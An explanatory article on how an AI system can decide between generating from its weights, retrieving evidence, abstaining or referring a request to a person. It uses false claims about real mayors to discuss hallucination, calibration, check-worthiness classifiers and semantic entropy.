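# Routing requests between generation, retrieval and human review according to how much factual accuracy they need

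## The choice between generating, retrieving, abstaining and asking a person

An AI system that writes text or makes pictures can produce the output from what its model learned in training, look the matter up first, decline, or pass the request to a person. Routing means choosing among these options, and the router is either a separate program in front of the model or a step in the model's own reasoning. A poor choice does the most harm when the output concerns real people and events, because a reader may believe something false and the person described has to deal with the consequences.

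Four requests about mayors illustrate most of the difficulties. One user wants a limerick about an invented mayor. A second asks for a real mayor's date of birth, a third asks whether that mayor ever faced a fraud charge, and a fourth wants a picture of that mayor at yesterday's protest.

The fraud question resembles a well-known case. In 2023, people in Hepburn Shire, Australia, told their mayor, Brian Hood, that ChatGPT listed him among the guilty in a foreign bribery case. Hood's lawyers said that he had reported the bribes and was never charged (Prakash, 2023, *ChatGPT falsely accused a mayor of bribery*). Hood planned to sue OpenAI, ChatGPT's maker, but later gave up, largely because of the cost (The Courier, *Hepburn Shire mayor Brian Hood drops lawsuit against tech giant*).

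Pictures have caused similar trouble. Williams (2026), in *AI deepfake accusation in College Park part of national trend, experts say*, described an image of Bianca Motley Broom, mayor of College Park, Georgia, kissing a man who is not her husband. She says it is an AI fake, and vulgar online abuse followed. In October 2026 a widely shared picture showed protesters with fireworks and Palestinian flags outside the Eiffel Tower. Full Fact (2026), in *Viral image of protesters waving Palestinian flags outside the Eiffel Tower*, identified it as AI-made from an invisible watermark and visual glitches. The people who made these pictures may have wanted false ones, and routing does little about that. But a user who wants an illustration of a protest, with no wish to deceive, can end up with a similarly false picture.

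### What comes out of the weights, and what retrieval adds

A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model is good at predicting the next word in a huge body of text. To answer a request, the model computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, picks one, appends it and repeats. Whatever it can produce this way without looking anything up is called its parametric knowledge, because weights are also known as parameters. The weights contain no list of facts that anyone could check, and the model produces a date of birth by the same kind of calculation as a rhyme in a limerick.

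Training text doesn't mark which statements are true. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that a model is trained only on examples of fluent language and has to approximate the overall pattern. That works for spelling, which follows rules, so larger models stop making spelling mistakes, but it doesn't work for birthdays, which follow no rule. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for co-author Adam Kalai's birthday, to be given only if known. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although his birthday is in autumn.

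Kalai and colleagues also proved a lower bound on such errors for a base model, which has been trained only to predict the next word. On arbitrary facts such as birthdays, its error rate should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning, which goes back to Alan Turing, is that the number of things seen only once indicates how many remain unseen. On this account, the model should reliably know Einstein's birthday but not that of a small-town mayor, which perhaps only one local newspaper ever printed.

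Researchers disagree about whether later training could remove these errors. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model will hallucinate (in the usual sense, state a falsehood confidently) on some inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system would never hallucinate if it answered only from a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and otherwise output "I don't know". Both can be right, because Xu and colleagues count any departure from the true answer as hallucination, including "I don't know". The system Kalai and colleagues describe is a crude router, since it chooses between looking up an answer, calculating one and abstaining.

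Image generators learn from pictures with captions. Most start from random noise and refine it over many steps until the result fits the prompt, and here too everything comes from the weights. *Agentic Image Generation in the Wild* (2026) points out that a generator can depict only entities it has learned, and *Gen-Searcher* (2026) lists public figures among the subjects that often need knowledge from outside the model. Yesterday's protest happened after training ended, so the weights contain nothing about it. The generator will still draw a street, a crowd, banners and a face, and viewers can't tell from the picture which parts have a factual basis and which are made up.

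Retrieval-augmented generation gives a language model documents to base its answer on. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) describes a system in which a retriever picks the most relevant passages from 21 million short chunks of Wikipedia, and a language model writes an answer using the question and those passages. To test whether the answers followed the documents, the researchers listed 82 world leadership positions that changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018 and asked the system who held each one. With a copy of Wikipedia from the matching year, the system got 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders right. With the other year's copy, it got 12% of the 2016 leaders and 4% of the 2018 leaders right.

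So an operator can update such a system without retraining by replacing its documents. The same numbers also mean that an outdated or mistaken document usually produces a wrong answer, and Lewis and colleagues accept that no external source will ever be entirely factual. The system can also answer from information stored in its weights. On one set of questions, it was right 11.8% of the time when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer. This is useful in a quiz, but in an answer about a fraud charge it means that a sentence may have no document behind it even though the system searched.

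Image systems have begun to work the same way. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a mode that uses live web search during image generation, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* covers the successor model. A retrieved picture that shows the generator what something looks like is called a reference image. *Agentic Image Generation in the Wild* notes that search engines may not yet have indexed pictures of something new, and that generators tend to copy everything in a reference image, including the background. A reference image also doesn't verify the event being depicted. A good photograph of the mayor at a ribbon-cutting shows the generator the mayor's face, but not whether the mayor went to the protest.

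### The five routes

A router can send a request down any of these routes:

- Free generation. The model produces the output from parametric knowledge alone.
- Generation from retrieved evidence. The system fetches documents or images and gives them to the model as input before it writes or draws.
- Returning the source itself. The user gets the court record, the news report or the press photograph, and the model adds nothing of substance.
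- Abstention. The system withholds an answer, for example by stating that it does not know.
- Referral. The request goes to a human reviewer.

One route may follow another. A search that finds nothing can end in abstention or in referral.

Abstention is easy to confuse with a negative answer. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a test of when systems with retrieval decline to answer, sorts responses into answers, abstentions and denials, which assert that the thing in question does not exist. When two other AI judges relabelled a sample of the responses, most of their disagreements with the original judge were over responses that abstained and then denied the premise anyway. The difference matters a great deal to the mayor. A system that says "I found no record of a fraud charge" is describing the result of its search, but if it says "the mayor never faced a fraud charge", it is making a claim about the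 mayor that could be false.

### Two separate questions

To choose well, the router has to estimate how accurate the output must be (the request's fidelity need) and how accurate each route would be (its competence). These are easy to confuse because hard questions are often also serious ones, but the four requests show the difference.

Suppose a model is asked for a prominent mayor's date of birth and for a limerick about an invented mayor, and it has learned the date as firmly as the form of a limerick. Free generation would then do about as well on either task. But the model could give a wrong date for a real person, whereas the limerick contains no fact to get wrong unless the invented name happens to belong to a real mayor. A wrong date is a nuisance in casual conversation and a more serious problem on an official form.

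The fidelity need is far higher for the fraud question than for the date, even if the model would be right 95% of the time on both, because a false yes accuses an innocent person and a false no hides something voters may want to know. The 95% is also less reassuring for fraud because most mayors have never faced a fraud charge. A model that answered "no" for every mayor would score very well without any information about them, but it would be wrong about every mayor who had been charged, and those are the ones about whom the question is worth asking.

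The protest picture needs high fidelity, which free generation is almost unable to provide. Reference images would help with the face. If a press photograph exists, returning it is better than generating an image. If the mayor stayed at home, no method can produce an accurate picture, and the useful response is to tell the user that.

A router that looked only at the model's confidence would treat the limerick and the fraud question alike. One that treated every request as serious would be too cautious, which can lower quality, among other drawbacks. *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (2026) tested an image system that searched for every prompt. On prompts that needed no outside knowledge, the generator Qwen-Image-2's score fell from 70.7 to 60.4, partly because retrieved pictures overrode things it already drew correctly.

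### Calibration

Judging a model's competence requires an estimate of how likely its answer is to be right, and the estimate is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that stated confidence matches how often the answers are right. Of the answers a calibrated model gives at 80% confidence, 80% should be right. Kalai and colleagues use the standard comparison with a weather forecaster, who is calibrated if it rains on about 80% of the days with an 80% forecast.

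Suppose a model answers 200 questions about mayors' dates of birth, 100 of them at 90% confidence and 100 at 60%. If 90 answers in the first group and 60 in the second are correct, the model is calibrated. A router that lets through only the first group answers half the questions with an error rate of 10%, compared with 25% if it let through every answer.

A different model might assign 75% confidence to each of its 200 answers and also get 150 right. That model is also calibrated, but its confidence is useless for routing because every answer has the same score. If it assigned 95% to every answer instead, it would be overconfident, and a router with a 90% threshold would pass along all 50 wrong dates. A router therefore needs confidence scores that match the model's accuracy on average and differ between right and wrong answers.

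There is evidence that real models supply calibrated probabilities to some extent. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, a model from 2023, on multiple-choice questions. The base model was well calibrated, but it became noticeably less so after reinforcement learning (further training on rewards for good responses). However, choosing among four options is very different from answering an open question, such as one about a mayor, and a model can be calibrated over a whole test while being badly overconfident on one kind of question within it.

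Calibration is also different from knowing a lot. OpenAI gives the example of a small model that knows no Māori and can simply decline a question in it, while a model that knows some has to judge how reliable its answer is. Current results fit this. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tests factual recall and subtracts wrong answers from right ones, with no penalty for declining. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% right and a net score of 67, which implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Of the questions it didn't get right, it therefore answered more than half wrongly. That share is lowest for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at 4%, and third lowest for LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%.

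### Three lines of research

The oldest work concerns abstaining. C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) studied pattern-recognition systems that may reject an input, and showed that the best rule is to answer only when confidence exceeds a threshold set by the penalty for rejecting. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the line of research from there to selective prediction, which El-Yaniv and Wiener formalized in 2010. Selective prediction uses two measures, coverage, which is the share of requests the system answers, and selective risk, which is the error rate among those answers. OpenAI's figures for two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, show why both are necessary. The model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and declined 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined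 52%. Their accuracy is nearly the same, but coverage falls from 99% to 48% and selective risk from about 76% to 54%. This line of research gives every rejected request a fixed penalty, regardless of who handles it next or how well.

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, objected to that and proposed learning to defer, which trains the model to decide when to hand over a case, using a loss that also counts the next decision-maker's errors. Their example is a model that screens for melanoma and is poor at spotting the kind without pigment. Under a reject rule, it passes those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at them, the model should decide despite its doubts. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed that the rule with the fewest errors defers whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as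 the model. This matters for the fraud question, because a reviewer with no access to court records may do no better than the model. But both papers deal with classification, where each case has one correct label from a short list, and their methods need records of the expert's decisions. Neither includes retrieval as an option. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) extends the theory to several experts, and one could treat a search system as one of them.

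Retrieval research developed largely apart from both. Lewis and colleagues retrieved passages for every question. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) tried adaptive retrieval, searching only when a signal suggested that the model's own memory was weak. On PopQA, a set of questions about subjects of varying fame, a version of GPT-3 reached 46.5% accuracy this way, 5.3 points above the best non-adaptive method. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gained much less because they had to search almost every time. These models are long out of date, but the newer image work also supports searching selectively. A limitation of this research is that the system always answers. It chooses between memory and documents to raise average accuracy, which gives every error the same weight, whether it is a wrong birthday or a wrong accusation.

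Research has begun to study these choices together. *DeclineCraft* measures abstention alongside retrieval and parametric knowledge. *READY or Not* (2026), on AI agents in companies, takes its measures from selective prediction and scores the agent and its human reviewers as one system, including the cost of review. Both improve on treating each choice alone, but they still need someone to supply the error cost, a number representing the harm of a wrong output. For requests about real people, that number varies enormously from one request to the next.

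## Judging how much factual accuracy a request needs

Before any output exists, a router has to estimate how much factual accuracy a request needs, using only the request's wording and any accompanying context. Most published methods estimate something related instead, such as whether a web search would improve the answer, whether the answer changes over time, or whether a professional fact-checker would want to examine a claim. These estimates are useful, but none of them measures the harm a wrong output would do.

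### What raises the need

The most important feature is whether the output refers to a real, identifiable person or thing. A limerick about an invented mayor can't misrepresent anyone. The output can identify someone without naming them, since "the mayor of Hepburn Shire in 2023" picks out one person just as well as "Brian Hood" does.

How much accuracy a request needs also depends on how people will read the output. Readers would take "The mayor sold the town hall to a circus" as a joke in a limerick but as an accusation in a briefing note. When someone asks whether a mayor ever faced a fraud charge, there is little doubt that they will take the reply as a statement of fact.

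Recent and changing facts fit the list a little awkwardly because they mainly reduce the model's competence. But they also raise the need for accuracy, since people act on news quickly, and in the first hours after a protest there may be no reliable account to correct a false one.

Harm to the person depicted should be judged separately from harm to the user. A user who gets bad advice about a tax form knows where it came from and can check it. The mayor isn't part of the conversation and, like Hood, may hear about the answer only from other people. Harm to the user still counts, so a question about a medicine's dose needs great accuracy even though the answer depicts nobody.

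Finally, how much accuracy a request needs depends on whether the output is likely to be reused. An answer that settles a private bet probably won't be passed on, but users ask for press releases, leaflets and pictures to show to other people, who won't see the prompt or any caveat in the chat.

A router should multiply these features rather than simply add them. With addition, a limerick in which an invented mayor murders the town clerk would score points for the gravity of the accusation, even though it accuses no real person. With multiplication, the risk to reputations falls to zero when a request refers to no real person or organization. The router would have to add any risk to the user separately.

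### Google's dynamic retrieval

Google published an early method of scoring requests in October 2024. *Gemini API and Google AI Studio now offer Grounding with Google Search* (Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick, 2024) announced that developers using the Gemini API, which lets outside software send prompts to Gemini models, could have the models base their answers on search results. Searching took extra time and cost $35 per 1,000 queries, so Google also offered dynamic retrieval, which searches only for some prompts.

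The system scores each prompt from 0 to 1, with a higher score when the answer is more likely to benefit from up-to-date information on the web. It searches if the score reaches a threshold, which is 0.3 by default but which developers can change. Google published scores for five example prompts. Google Cloud's *Generate grounded answers with RAG* describes the same mechanism in another product, with nearly identical examples but a default threshold of 0.7.

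| Request | Score | Search at 0.3? | Search at 0.7? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A poem about peonies | 0.13 | No | No |
| A toy for a two-year-old | 0.36 | Yes | No |
| An Asian-inspired guacamole recipe | 0.55 | Yes | No |
| What a certain Google product is and how its billing works | 0.72 | Yes | Yes |
| The winner of the latest Formula 1 Grand Prix | 0.97 | Yes | Yes |

At the default threshold of 0.3, the toy request would trigger a search, although Google says the answer doesn't need one. The guacamole recipe would also trigger a search, which Google considers useful but not strictly required. A threshold of 0.7 avoids both searches, but the question about Google's product scores only 0.02 above it. Google advised developers to collect typical prompts, sort them by score and pick a threshold that suited their application.

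For routing, the choice of threshold is a smaller problem than what the score measures. The score estimates how much fresh web pages would help, not how much harm a wrong answer could do. It is therefore reasonable that a request for a toy for a two-year-old scores much lower than a question about who won a Grand Prix. But a bad toy suggestion could do far more damage than naming the wrong winner, because a two-year-old can choke on small parts. A question about whether a mayor faced a fraud charge in 1998 might also score low, because the answer hasn't changed in decades. Developers could have partly worked around this by setting a different threshold in each API request. For example, they could have used a threshold of 0.05 for prompts about living people if they had some other way of spotting those prompts.

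Dynamic retrieval worked with Gemini 1.0 and 1.5 but, as Google Cloud noted, not with Gemini 2.0. Under Google's newer instructions, which cover models up to Gemini 3.8 Flash, the developer switches on a search tool, and the model analyses the prompt to determine whether a search could improve the answer. The criterion is roughly the same as before, but the instructions no longer include a score to inspect or a threshold to adjust.

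### How current assistants decide

Chat assistants also leave much of the decision about when to search to the model, so researchers have had to infer the rule from its behaviour. In *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) put 400 questions to OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, half with stable answers and half with answers that change, and recorded when it searched. Whether the answer changes correlated with searching at 0.66 or more, while measures of uncertainty correlated at no more than 0.36. The uncertainty measures came from other models, so they may understate the effect of GPT-4o's own uncertainty. Still, GPT-4o seems to have searched mainly to get current information.

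Newer models differ widely in how often they choose to search. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gave four of them the same 1,000 prompts from real users. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140, DeepSeek-v4-flash for 584, xAI's Grok-4.3 for 766 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. A model that knows more has less reason to search, which could justify some of the gap, but it is hard to believe that Claude Sonnet 4.6 lacked the knowledge for nearly six times as many prompts as GPT-5.3-chat. On the prompts for which each model chose to search, searching raised GPT-5.3-chat's factuality score from 2.81 to 3.50 out of 5, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell slightly, from 3.41 to 3.29. An AI judge gave these scores, and in a check of 30 answers it came within one point of the typical human rating only 67% of the time. The study also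 excluded prompts with personal information, so we can learn little from it about requests concerning private individuals.

Part of the difference comes from the system prompt, the instructions that a company places before the user's message. Amani and colleagues used unofficial copies of some of OpenAI's system prompts, which people had extracted and posted online, and swapped the search rules between models. The older model o4-mini ran searches on 634 prompts under its own rules and on 478 under those of GPT-5.3-chat. GPT-5.3-chat ran searches on 140 prompts under its own rules and on only 169 under o4-mini's, even though those include an instruction to err on the side of searching too much. The models' own tendencies evidently matter more than the written rules.

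The extracted rules for GPT-5.3-chat come fairly close to estimating how much factual accuracy a request needs. They require a search for information about contemporary people, for time-sensitive topics, and for questions where an error could have serious consequences, such as those about law, medicine, finance, election results and government office-holders. They exempt casual chat and "creative writing when no references are required". The examples don't include damage to the reputation of the person described. A direct question about a mayor would trigger a search anyway, under the rule on people, but a story about the same mayor might be exempt. The rules for o4-mini handle one such case better, because they require the model to look up who the current president is before making a picture of that person.

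Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic's *System prompts* covers one version of Claude's instructions, which the company uses in some chats with search turned off. Anthropic doesn't publish the versions it uses with search turned on.

### Classifying requests and claims

A router could instead rely on a separate classifier, the simplest of which sorts requests by what the user wants. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of the pages that AI search engines cite, uses a scheme with separate categories for factual lookup and creative generation, and the creative category includes satire, poetry and storytelling. The request filter in *LifeSearch* (2026), a test of research agents, classifies pure creative writing as unrelated to search. It also checks whether a request presupposes a particular recent event. The second check is useful because a request like "write something funny about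 what the mayor did last night" is creative but still depends on a fact.

Evaluations also commonly exempt creative work from factual accuracy requirements. *HAD* (2025) excludes artistic or creative fiction from the fabricated facts in its list of hallucination types. Amani and colleagues instructed their AI judge to treat factuality in creative requests as internal consistency, regardless of real-world truth. By that standard, a consistent story in which a real mayor takes bribes would get full marks for factuality.

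Classifiers can recognise changeable facts fairly well. Pletenev and colleagues trained a small model on 3,487 questions that people had labelled as having stable or changing answers. They measured it by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of flagged items that were flagged correctly with the share of relevant items that were found. The model scored 0.906 across seven languages, compared with 0.807 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 0.637 for random guessing. Some of its errors concerned living people, such as treating the number of works Stephen King has written as fixed. To avoid such errors, a classifier needs information on whether the person is still alive, which may itself require a search.

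Fact-checkers need a related tool because they can check only a small share of the claims they see. *MultiCW* (Hyben, Kula and colleagues, 2026) counts a claim as check-worthy if it matters for public policy, health or safety, is controversial, could influence opinion or behaviour, or comes from an influential source. It excludes opinions, trivia, common knowledge and claims that would do little harm if false. On a test set split evenly between check-worthy and other claims, the best model trained for the task was right 92% of the time (97% on formal text and 88% on informal text such as social media posts). The best general-purpose language model reached 79% without such training, though the models tested are now old. The trained models often missed implicit and sarcastic claims, so they may handle satire poorly.

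The 97% probably overstates how well the model identifies check-worthy claims. The formal check-worthy claims came largely from fact-checking articles and the other formal examples from Wikipedia, so a model could score well just by telling the two writing styles apart. Treating Wikipedia sentences as common knowledge also suits a fact-checker better than a router, because a language model can get a routine biographical detail wrong even when encyclopedias have it right.

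More recent models still find the task difficult. Amatya, V and Setty (2026), in *Calibrating Small Language Models for Claim Check-Worthiness Detection*, tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 on statements from the 2016 US presidential debates and on a second, more varied collection. F1 was between 0.83 and 0.86 overall, but only between 0.63 and 0.76 for the check-worthy statements. The researchers then corrected each score using similar statements that people had already labelled:

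corrected score = model's score + average of (human label − model's score) over the *k* most similar statements

The human label is 1 for check-worthy and 0 otherwise. If the model scored similar statements too low by 0.4 on average, the new statement gets an extra 0.4. Using five similar statements for each correction raised Claude Opus 4.6's overall F1 on the second collection from 0.855 to 0.899. An operator could use the same method to judge how much factual accuracy a request needs, and could change the policy later by relabelling examples, without retraining the model. But it isn't safe to rely on the correction alone. The small model Gemma 3 4B gave a candidate's statement "I have no loans from Russia" a score of 0.30, too low to count as check-worthy, and the correction lowered it to −0.33.

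Check-worthiness also differs from fidelity need in which claims rank highest. Amatya and colleagues used a prompt that gives the highest priority to society-level claims and those backed by statistics or studies, and a low priority to isolated incidents and hearsay. A false report that a small-town mayor took a bribe could easily count as an isolated incident and get a low priority, even though it would matter a great deal to the mayor.

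If few requests need high factual accuracy, most of the requests that even a good classifier flags could be ordinary ones. Suppose 200 of every 10,000 requests need high accuracy, and a classifier is right 92% of the time on both kinds. It would catch 184 of the 200 and miss 16, but it would also flag 784 ordinary requests, so only about one flag in five would be correct. That may be acceptable if a flag leads to a search, but sending every flagged request to a person would be much more expensive.

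### Hard cases

A request labelled "creative" may still need factual accuracy, as satire shows. Suppose a user wants a mock news report in which a real mayor replaces the city's buses with camels. Nobody will believe the camels are real, so that detail doesn't need to be accurate. But readers will assume the joke's premise is true, perhaps that the mayor cut the bus budget. If the mayor raised the budget, the piece misleads even readers who get the joke. Readers may also believe a plausible invention, such as a mock report that the mayor accepted a holiday from a property developer. The router should therefore have the system look up the premise, and it should treat invented misconduct as needing high accuracy whenever readers might believe it.

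Readers of historical fiction expect invented dialogue but mostly don't expect invented wars. A novel about a mayor during an epidemic in the 1850s can make up what the mayor said at dinner, but many readers will remember its account of the epidemic as history. Because the mayor died long ago, most of the risk of personal harm is gone, and the need for accuracy depends largely on whether the user wants the dates right or wants a world in which the epidemic never came. The system can easily ask.

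Docudrama needs much more accuracy. It dramatizes real events, often with living people under their own names. Viewers assume that the main events happened, but they can't tell which scenes come from the record. A writer can reasonably invent the small talk before a council vote, but a scene in which the mayor pockets an envelope of cash is an accusation. A system should write that scene only from strong evidence, such as a conviction. Generation from retrieved evidence suits docudrama, ideally with a list of the details the model invented.

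How much factual accuracy an illustration needs depends on where it will appear, which the router often can't see. A picture of an anonymous crowd is probably harmless in an essay on the right to protest. If an editor puts the same picture beside a report on yesterday's protest, readers will take it as evidence of how many people came and what they carried. A landmark or a flag can tie a picture to a real event even without a caption. A style that nobody could mistake for a photograph lowers the risk that readers will treat the picture as evidence.

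A fictional character can accidentally match a real person. An invented mayor called John Smith is unlikely to be taken for anyone in particular, but an unusual name combined with a particular town may describe a real mayor whom the user has never heard of. The match won't be apparent from the request, and the model may have no information about the mayor. One solution is to run a quick search for the name together with the office and the town, and change the name if the search finds someone. This search supplies no facts for the story, but a rule that exempts creative writing from search would still prevent it. An operator who finds it too expensive to run for every story could limit it to stories that give a character a full name and attribute wrongdoing to that character.

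### Splitting a mixed request

Many requests mix fact and invention, so a single score for how much accuracy they need fits them badly. A speech for a mayor's retirement party might include a joke about council meetings that last until dawn, the year the mayor took office, a line crediting the mayor with the new library, and a remark that a court cleared the mayor of fraud. The joke is obvious exaggeration and needs no checking. A wrong year would be embarrassing, and other people may deserve credit for the library, so both claims need a quick search. The remark about fraud needs strong evidence, even though it is meant kindly, because it implies that the mayor once stood trial.

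If the system has to choose one route for the whole speech, it should use the route required by the claim that needs the most accuracy. Averaging across claims would hide the risk, since three harmless lines don't make up for a false statement about a trial. The risk of an error also grows with the number of claims. If each of ten claims has an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%.

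Some claims appear only while the model is writing, so the system has to split the draft as well as the request. Amani and colleagues told a language model to split finished answers into standalone sentences, one for each claim, replacing pronouns with what they refer to, breaking up compound sentences and keeping any negation or uncertainty. A second model with web access then rated each claim from 1 to 5. In GPT-5.3-chat's answers, claims supported by their own citations averaged 3.47, while claims with no source, which probably came from the model's weights, averaged 2.60. The claims without sources may also have been harder, but the gap is still a good reason to judge claims separately.

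Splitting a text into separate claims can miss insinuation. Suppose a text reports that the mayor spent May at a developer's villa and that the council approved the developer's tower in June. Both claims may be true, yet together they suggest a bribe. Amani and colleagues instructed their splitter not to infer anything unstated, which stops it from inventing claims but would also make it miss the suggestion of bribery. For text about real people, a system probably needs a second check of what readers would conclude from the whole passage.

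Mixing creative and factual writing may also make the facts less accurate. Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, studied two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They replaced the output of one internal component at a time with its average value to see which replacements made stories less creative. For several of the ten components most important for creativity, the same replacement improved accuracy on factual questions, by clearly more than it did for 200 randomly chosen components. The researchers tested stories and factual questions separately, so it is a guess that a playful speech would contain more errors than a dry one. If it does, the system could establish the facts first and add the jokes afterwards.

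### Whether the user may declare the need

Users know things that a router doesn't, such as whether a text is for a novel or a newspaper, so a system should rely on what users say about some of these things. *What Makes a Good Natural Language Prompt?* (2025) rates prompts partly on how clearly they specify when to put creativity or accuracy first.

A reasonable policy would let users raise the accuracy requirement freely but lower it only for risks that are their own. Raising it is almost always fine, since it requires little more than a search. Someone who wants a quick guess at a date for a pub quiz bears the consequences if it is wrong, but when a user writes "this is fiction" before asking for a realistic news report of a mayor's arrest, the risk falls on the mayor. The user's statement would still count as evidence of how the first reader will understand the output.

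OpenAI's rules don't seem to make this distinction, at least in the extracted version for GPT-5.3-chat. They require a search when an error could have serious consequences, but forbid one whenever the user asks the model not to use the web, with no stated exception. A model that follows the second rule could still decline to answer.

A user's declaration of creative intent also stops being useful once the output leaves the conversation. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) separates creativity from hallucination partly by intention, since creativity is deliberate and hallucination usually isn't, though it accepts a grey zone. Someone who receives a screenshot a week later doesn't know what the user intended. A search engine may also index the text and supply it to another AI system as evidence.

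The router should therefore allow for the chance that the output will circulate without its label. Suppose, for illustration, that this chance is 2% for a realistic fake report, and that a believed accusation does 1,000 times as much harm as a wrong birthday. The report's expected harm is then 20 times that of a birthday that is certainly wrong, so even a small chance of reuse can outweigh a sincere declaration.

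The system can reduce that chance by putting signs of fiction in the output itself. A disclaimer in the chat is the weakest option because users rarely copy it. A headline marked as satire is more likely to stay with the text, although a screenshot may leave it out. For a realistic story about misconduct, the safest choice is usually to change the mayor's name and town, after checking that the new ones don't match a real person or place.

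## Estimating whether the model knows the answer

Once a router has judged how accurate an answer must be, it has to estimate whether the model will get it right. It can use the probabilities the model assigns to its words, whether the model's answers agree when it is asked the same question several times, the model's stated confidence, its internal activations, or how well known the subject is. The choice depends partly on access. Anyone who can query the model can compare its answers, but reading its activations usually requires a copy of the weights.

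Researchers often compare such signals by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect signal has an AUROC of 1, and random scores give 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a signal can have a high AUROC and still be badly calibrated.

### Token probabilities

Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens (its words or pieces of words) gives the probability of the whole answer. If the model assigns 0.9 to the year of a mayor's birth, 0.4 to the month and 0.3 to the day, the full date has a probability of about 0.11, so there is good reason to doubt it. The product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers often average the logarithms of the probabilities instead. Either method takes almost no extra computation because the model computes the token probabilities anyway, but a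 provider may not release them. OpenAI didn't at first for GPT-4.

Token probabilities mix up doubt about a fact with doubt about how to phrase it. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" split the probability of one answer, so each looks less certain than the fact is. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) measured this effect on six open models and five sets of questions in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. Entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible outputs, reached an average AUROC of only 0.691 when computed over exact wordings.

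### Repeated answers and semantic entropy

A router can also ask the model the same question several times. Models usually pick each token partly at random, so a guess tends to change between attempts, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai. The simplest measure of agreement, often called self-consistency, is the share of attempts that give the most common answer. But a program that compares answers word for word will again count different phrasings of the same answer as different answers.

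Farquhar and colleagues solve this by grouping the answers by meaning first. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which a second language model judges. The semantic entropy of a question *x* is then

SE(*x*) = −Σ P(*c* | *x*) log P(*c* | *x*)

where the sum runs over the groups *c*, and P(*c* | *x*) is the total probability of the answers in a group. If the provider doesn't release probabilities, the share of sampled answers in each group works about as well.

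Suppose a model answers a question about a mayor's date of birth five times:

- "12 May 1961"
- "The mayor was born on May 12, 1961."
- "It was 12 May 1961."
- "3 March 1958"
- "9 October 1964"

If a model gives five differently worded answers to a question about a date, and the first three mean the same while the other two each give a different date, the groups have shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. With natural logarithms, the semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 0.95. Five matching dates would give 0 and five different ones about 1.61. Comparing exact wordings would also give about 1.61, because no two answers are identical, even though three agree.

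Semantic entropy raised the average AUROC to 0.790, but it takes a lot of computation. Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten answers per question and then had to compare their meanings. Longer texts take even more computation. The researchers had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who had a Wikipedia page but little else about them online, and extracted 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and they averaged the semantic entropy over the questions. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true, although 21 people is a small sample.

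The grouping step can wrongly separate answers that differ only in how specific they are. When some answers gave the launch date of a television service as 1 October 1998 and others just as 1998, the method put them in different groups and flagged a correct answer as doubtful. For dates of birth, an operator would have to decide whether the year alone is enough.

### Why entropy alone is insufficient

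A more serious problem is that a model can give the same wrong answer every time. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on trivia and medical questions and found that this happens often enough to matter. For Qwen3 4B, semantic entropy was close to zero on a substantial share of the trivia questions. The model got some of these right and others wrong, and no entropy threshold could separate the two.

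This limits how low the error rate can go. With Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, a system using entropy alone could not get the error rate among its answers down to 15% without declining nearly every question. An operator who had promised a 10% error rate would have had to miss that target or stop using the system.

Phillips and colleagues therefore added a correctness probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing the question). They trained the probe on questions that they knew the model had answered correctly or incorrectly, and trained a second classifier to combine the probe's output with the semantic entropy score. The two signals fail in different cases. On trivia, semantic entropy did better for Llama 3.2 3B (an AUROC of 0.884 against 0.813), while the probe did better for Qwen3 4B (0.888 against 0.844). The combination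 usually beat entropy alone and kept the actual error rate closer to the target.

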